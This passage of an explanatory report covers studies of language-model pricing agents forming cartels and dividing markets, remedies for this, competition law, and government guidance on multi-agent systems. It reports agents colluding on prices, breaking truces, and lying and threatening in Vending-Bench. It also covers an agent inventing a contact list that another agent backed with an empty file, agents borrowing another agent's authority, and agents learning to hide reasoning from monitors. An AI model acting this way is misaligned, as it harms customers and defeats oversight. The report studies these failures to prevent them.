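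In some runs with the profit wording, prices rose above the monopoly level, so both firms would have earned more by charging less. Some of the overpricing was therefore probably poor judgement rather than successful collusion, though customers paid more in either case.

Newer models still price this way, but to different degrees. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was 1.79, and the firms' average profit was 27.2, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under a monopoly. Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit wording. With the undercutting wording, they did so in only 29% of runs, and the average price was below the competitive level.

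### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Two firms could each make two products. Each firm could make one of them for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its competitor had the opposite costs. If the firms together made Q units of a product, it sold for

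Price = 100 − Q/2

Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about 63 each. If each firm made only its cheaper product, it would make 60 units and sell them for 70 each, raising its profit from about 1,444 to 1,800 per round. A firm could earn another 200 in one round by re-entering its competitor's market with 20 units, but the competitor could then do the same.

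The agents could not communicate and did not know how many rounds they would play. In a 50-round run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one product. Consumer surplus, the gap between the most that customers would have paid and what they did pay, fell to about 73% of its competitive level. A perfect cartel would have reduced it to 67%. The firms also divided the market even when their costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

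Lin and colleagues tested six models, each against a copy of itself. Many divided the market, but only a few also limited production enough to harm consumers. Agents that divide the products between themselves but keep making a lot of each may do consumers little harm.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock, negotiate with suppliers and handle refunds, and they can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

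According to Anderson, Anthropic traced such behaviour to two kinds of training, one in business skills and one in resisting hostile agents. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that the company used this training for Opus 4.7 but not for Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the cartels, lies and threats then disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) no longer found deception or power-seeking, but it did find that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. The training probably made the cartels more common, but it cannot be their only cause.

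Leaving it out also had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 did worse at running a business, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, suggests that the change made the model less resistant to manipulation. A seller's agent needs some of that resistance to protect the seller.

The improvement did not carry over to Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks after its post on Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three models to initiate price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

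Cartels were less stable in a later contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined several schemes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also finished with the most money, an average of $11,182.

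Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and splitting up the products. A company therefore cannot assume that an agent will obey competition law just because it can identify a possible violation.

### Do simple markets exaggerate the risk?

These markets lack much of what makes cartels fail. Most have two sellers, stable costs, no new competitors, and a formula in place of customers. Real customers can bargain, wait or send their own agents to compare offers. Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, concludes that coordination is highly stable between two sellers, weaker among three or four, and hard to sustain among five or more. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of three to eight, but Anthropic did not report how group size affected the outcome.

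The instructions may also push agents towards extreme behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, describes a version of the Arena in which the instructions threatened to shut down agents that made too little money. Few companies would include such a threat, though many would set a profit target. Fish and colleagues' agents charged high prices even without the threat.

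Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different instructions. In the last case, the agent with the undercutting wording earned more than its competitor. An owner who noticed this might switch to that wording, which would push prices down.

The German petrol stations described earlier show that pricing algorithms can raise margins in a real market too. Petrol stations have few local competitors, similar products and public prices, much like the sellers in these experiments. The results are therefore most relevant to such markets and don't show that prices would rise as much in a marketplace with hundreds of sellers. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies already using generative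 AI for pricing.

### Warnings, penalties and new competitors

Removing private channels prevents agents from negotiating a price floor, but they can still respond to each other's public prices. Hiding those prices would also make it harder for customers to compare offers.

Garra tested three other remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first was a warning in the agents' instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a penalty that grew when a firm kept its price above the competitive level. The agents did not know the rule and saw only that their profits fell. The third was an extra seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level.

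Garra measured the results with an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

Index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

With no remedy and the profit wording, for example, the average price was 1.73, so the index was (1.73 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.57. The table shows results from seven runs with each wording.

| Remedy | Index, profit wording | Index, undercutting wording | Runs above the competitive price, profit wording |
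|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The additional seller lowered prices most, even though Garra compared prices with a lower competitive price that accounted for the new seller. But the new seller set its prices at random, so the other two sellers could not draw it into a cartel. A third language-model agent might have joined them, as Anthropic's did. Garra also considers the penalty more practical, because a regulator cannot easily add a real seller to every market.

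In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban with enforced rules in the two-product market that Lin and colleagues had designed. The ban was text in the agents' instructions that prohibited collusion and market division. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs.

The enforced rules were set out in a governance graph, a public description of the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another. A firm starts as active. Ordinary software looks for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. If there is evidence of collusion, the firm gets a warning, then fines and finally a temporary suspension from the market. The fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm can return to good standing by changing its behaviour,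 and every round the agents receive a notice of their status and how to improve it.

For the rules to deter collusion, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain:

Chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

When the firms in Lin and colleagues' market divide it perfectly, each earns about 356 more profit per round. If the software caught them half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 711 to cancel that gain.

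The researchers ran each condition 90 times and graded the signs of market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe signs | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, though pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents did worse with it, averaging a grade of 3.60 instead of 2.93. The enforced rules improved the grade for all six pairings. At least one sanction occurred in 81 of the 90 runs, and the software issued 427 fines in total, so the rules did not work by threat alone.

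It is less clear how much customers would have gained. The software penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the grades measured both behaviours. An agent could improve its grade by making some of each product without lowering prices much. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. A real regulator would also have to estimate what competition would look like. The researchers could calculate this because they had set the firms' costs and the demand.

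### What competition law can reach

Competition law distinguishes price agreements from parallel pricing, in which each seller sets its own price after watching the others. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and price-fixing agreements are the clearest example. But in *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

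The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is somewhat broader. It also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, for instance by telling each other their planned prices. Firms may still respond to what they see competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* case (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else can plausibly explain them. The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a very similar prohibition.

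Under these rules, agents that agree on price floors in a private channel, as in one version of Anthropic's test, resemble an ordinary cartel, and their messages could serve as evidence. Agents that only match prices on a public list, as in the other version, leave no such evidence, and their owners may have done nothing illegal. If a company removes the private channel but prices stay high, customers still overpay and the authorities have a weaker case.

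Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement between people is no defence. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, because it and a competitor had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used repricing software to keep to the deal. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for a pricing algorithm it controls, much as it is for an employee.

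An agreement that agents reach without their owners' knowledge is a harder case. Ghaemi points out that antitrust law relies on evidence of intent and agreement, which are difficult to establish when the coordination comes from software pursuing a profit goal. US prosecutors have signalled that they will not accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning concerns how companies should supervise their software, and it does not make tacit collusion illegal.

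Some rules cover more conduct. A California law in force since January 2026 targets pricing algorithms that several competitors use, but it still requires an agreement or pressure on another business to adopt the recommended price. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. The commission relied on Section 5 against Amazon's Project Nessie, as Schwartz (2026) explains in the *Stanford Law Review*. According to the complaint, this software raised Amazon's prices, kept them high if competitors followed, and brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit. The commission did not claim that Nessie violated the Sherman Act.

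The UK can also investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any firm broke the law. In 2014, the Competition Commission used this power against coordination among cement producers and required one of them to sell a plant.

A general ban on tacit collusion would be hard to write, because a seller that matches a competitor's price may simply be competing. A court would have to tell the seller to ignore public information or decide what price the seller should have charged. The agents' instructions may not help identify collusion either, since a merchant could choose the wording about profit in good faith. The agents' written plans might be more useful, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected mentioned a price war.

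## Official guidance for organisations that deploy teams of agents

In 2026, the Australian and Singaporean governments published advice on how organisations can prevent harm when their agents work together or interact with other people's agents. The advice is broader than competition law, which deals with one kind of harm, mostly after it has happened.

### Who wrote the guidance and whether it binds anyone

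Reid and four colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the Australian report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, with funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They addressed it to organisations that deploy agents, policymakers, safety researchers and standards bodies. The report is not binding. It contains controls to choose from but no policy recommendations, and the department states that publication does not commit the government to any course of action.

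Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that build their own agents or use other companies' products. A minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added a discussion of multi-agent risks. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

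### Three tiers of shared control

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report focused on finding and analysing failures inside one organisation. The 2026 report adds remedies and sorts systems into three tiers, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share. The table gives examples from each tier. Each tier is also subject to the failures of the tiers above it.

| Who governs the agents | Failures | Proposed controls | Open problems |
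|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Misread messages, spreading errors, false consensus, leaked data, subagents that outlive their orchestrator | Messages with fixed fields, a final check against the original request, an identity and log for each agent | Testing whole systems, approving agents whose possible actions nobody can list, keeping reasoning readable, sharing data on failures |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Different meanings for the same words, deceptive bargaining, collusion, unauthorised purchases | Agreed definitions, joint tests, signed logs, cooling-off periods | Incompatible standards, too few places to test different firms' agents together |
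| No common authority | One agent posing as many, compromised public tools, agents that copy themselves | Narrow tasks, few tools, distrust of unknown agents | Trusted identities and reputations, emergency stops across platforms |

### A company with a team of coding agents

When a company uses a team of agents to maintain its payroll software, the arrangement falls in the first tier, even if another firm supplies the model. This is because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent. The company can therefore apply every first-tier control itself.

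Both documents recommend that the company decide in advance who is responsible. IMDA suggests that leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. It also recommends tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, though the last option works only if somebody is responsible for the supervising agent. Reid and colleagues are stricter and want a named owner for each agent. They also warn that some harm results from many individually reasonable steps, so it may not be possible to identify a single culprit even from a complete log. Assigning responsibility to roles beforehand keeps somebody accountable in such cases.

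An agent without access to a company's salary database could ask an agent with access to open it. If the second agent assumes the request is legitimate, the first can use authority it should not have. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every sensitive action and giving each subagent narrower permissions than its orchestrator. When the company stops an orchestrator, its subagents should stop too.

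IMDA also warns that errors can spread through a team, and its example is much like the factory in Reid and colleagues' 2025 report. That report also describes a real case from AI Village. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

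Both documents recommend messages with fixed fields to reduce misunderstandings. If a travel request leaves the departure airport blank, for instance, the booking agent can ask for it instead of guessing. But fixed fields do not stop an agent from entering an invented figure, and they would not have exposed the empty file. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend recording where shared files come from and checking the final result against the original request.

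A second agent may not catch the error either. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A reviewing agent that uses another developer's model may help, but the company cannot assume that its mistakes are independent of the first agent's.

IMDA's advice to limit shared memory protects salary data, but agents that see only part of a job may not notice that the job as a whole is harmful. This is one way groups can behave worse than their members. The company could keep salary records away from most agents while letting all of them read the purpose and safety requirements of the work.

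### Human approval that works

IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. The companies in its case studies set different limits. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval each session to edit them. A user can permanently approve a command for a project, though CodeBuddy asks again if a later use looks suspicious. Dayos, a company that automates office work, never lets its agent deploy software to live systems or change security settings.

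Approval protects the company only if the reviewer pays attention. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents and how quickly they decide. A low rate of overruling may mean either that reviewers approve everything or that the agents make few mistakes. Reid and colleagues propose a better test, slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when it gets too high. OpenAI's engineers, who could comfortably supervise only three to five coding agents, would reach such a limit quickly.

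The payroll team can also leave the first tier without anyone deciding it should. This happens if an agent connects to a tool from a public directory, because the agent then depends on software the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues cite research in which the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The company can prevent such connections by allowing agents to use only tools it has approved.

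### A shopper's agent and a shop's agent

Suppose a shopper's agent contacts a shop's agent to buy a coffee machine. The interaction is in the second tier if the shopper has an account and can be relied on to follow the shop's terms, and in the third if the shop doesn't know whose agent it is dealing with. A shop that built its agent for human customers may not realise that it has left the first tier, because a shopper's agent can use the same chat window as a person.

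The shop's duties regarding its own agent are fairly clear. It should limit what the agent can promise, keep a log and treat incoming messages as untrusted. In one of IMDA's case studies, Stability Solutions goes further by having employees read outside messages before its public-facing agent receives them. That is practical for an agent that answers questions about the company, but a busy shop doing this would lose most of the benefit of automation.

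IMDA's advice on other companies' agents suits suppliers' agents better than customers' agents. It recommends contracts that divide responsibilities, disclosure of how an agent handles data, and access to records of its actions. The drug company MSD confines its suppliers' agents to their own products by default. A shop can ask for such terms when it buys an agent, but it has little power to demand them from every customer.

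On the shopper's side, responsibility depends on where the agent came from. If a company provides it, IMDA expects the company to explain what the agent can do, what data it can use and what the shopper is responsible for. A shopper who runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw at home has no company to explain these things. Reid and colleagues consider personal agents only when they deal with an organisation, and leave sales between two private people's agents to future work.

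One side is responsible for preventing some mistakes, while others need shared rules. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. But only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period in which to cancel.

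Misunderstandings are harder for one side to prevent on its own. In another of their examples, two agents exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. This happens even though both agents used the agreed form, so the firms also have to agree on what its fields mean.

### Who may inspect the messages

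The company with the payroll team can read everything its agents write to each other. In a sale, the shop and the shopper can each keep the messages their own agent sent and received, but neither can demand to see the other agent's private plans. If the two sides' records differ, somebody has to decide which to believe.

A marketplace operator can settle this in its terms. Reid and colleagues suggest confining agents to monitored channels, requiring firms to share monitoring data, and having each firm sign its own log. A signature shows that the firm stands by the record but doesn't prove that the record is true. On the open web, nobody has the authority to impose such terms, and nobody is responsible for looking for patterns across shops.

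Voluntary monitoring is less reliable for price collusion, because sellers profit from colluding. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace whose terms require sellers to report collusive reasoning by their own agents and withdraw those agents, but sellers have little reason to look hard for such reasoning. The marketplace can also watch for matching price rises without relying on the sellers' honesty, but matching prices alone do not prove collusion.

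If training penalises agents for what a monitor finds in their messages, they may learn to hide it, which would make them harder to inspect. Reid and colleagues advise keeping both the messages and the monitor's scores out of training. A shop cannot check whether the developer of a shopper's agent has followed this advice.

Even identifying the other agent can be difficult. Payment firms have begun to help. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But no widely trusted body issues identities for agents in general. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. If a shop trusted an agent because many other agents vouched for it, one person might control them all.

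No one is responsible for emergency stops across platforms either. A company can shut down its own agents and a marketplace can suspend trading, but no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. They leave it to lawmakers and legal scholars to decide who should have the power to order such a stop.

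### Testing the whole system

Both documents warn that testing agents one at a time can miss failures that arise when they interact. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the agents as they will run and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment. Testers should start with few agents and limited powers, then deliberately cause faults, such as a missing subagent or a corrupted message, and see whether the team recovers. For the payroll team, this means testing the whole process from a request to finished software.

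Such tests are expensive because each has to run many times to capture the different outcomes that the same starting point can produce. They also become outdated as agents and their surroundings change. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues therefore advised combining simulations with data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks. IMDA similarly recommends a gradual release with continuous monitoring.

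The shop cannot assemble its whole system, because it does not have the shoppers' agents. Reid and colleagues suggest joint tests where shared rules allow them, and simulated customers elsewhere. These customers could be copies of the shop's own agent, but copies are likely to make similar choices, so the test may miss how other agents would behave.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, give deployers only limited help with this. Anderson found few multi-agent tests in them. One of these, Vending-Bench Arena, can show that a model joins price cartels, which matters to the shop, but it reveals little about whether the payroll team would lose a safety requirement. The test of malicious coding requests in Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used only one agent, and Anthropic published its August experiments on teams separately.

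A system card can still contain information useful for supervising a team. Reid and colleagues note, for example, that the card for Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to write reasoning that people cannot follow. A company that planned to supervise its agents by reading their reasoning would need to know this before choosing the model.

Developers cannot test every team of agents that customers might build, so the deploying company still has to do the final testing. But developers could report how each new model behaves with copies of itself and with other companies' models, including when one agent is wrong or dishonest. Deployers would then know which failures to look for first.
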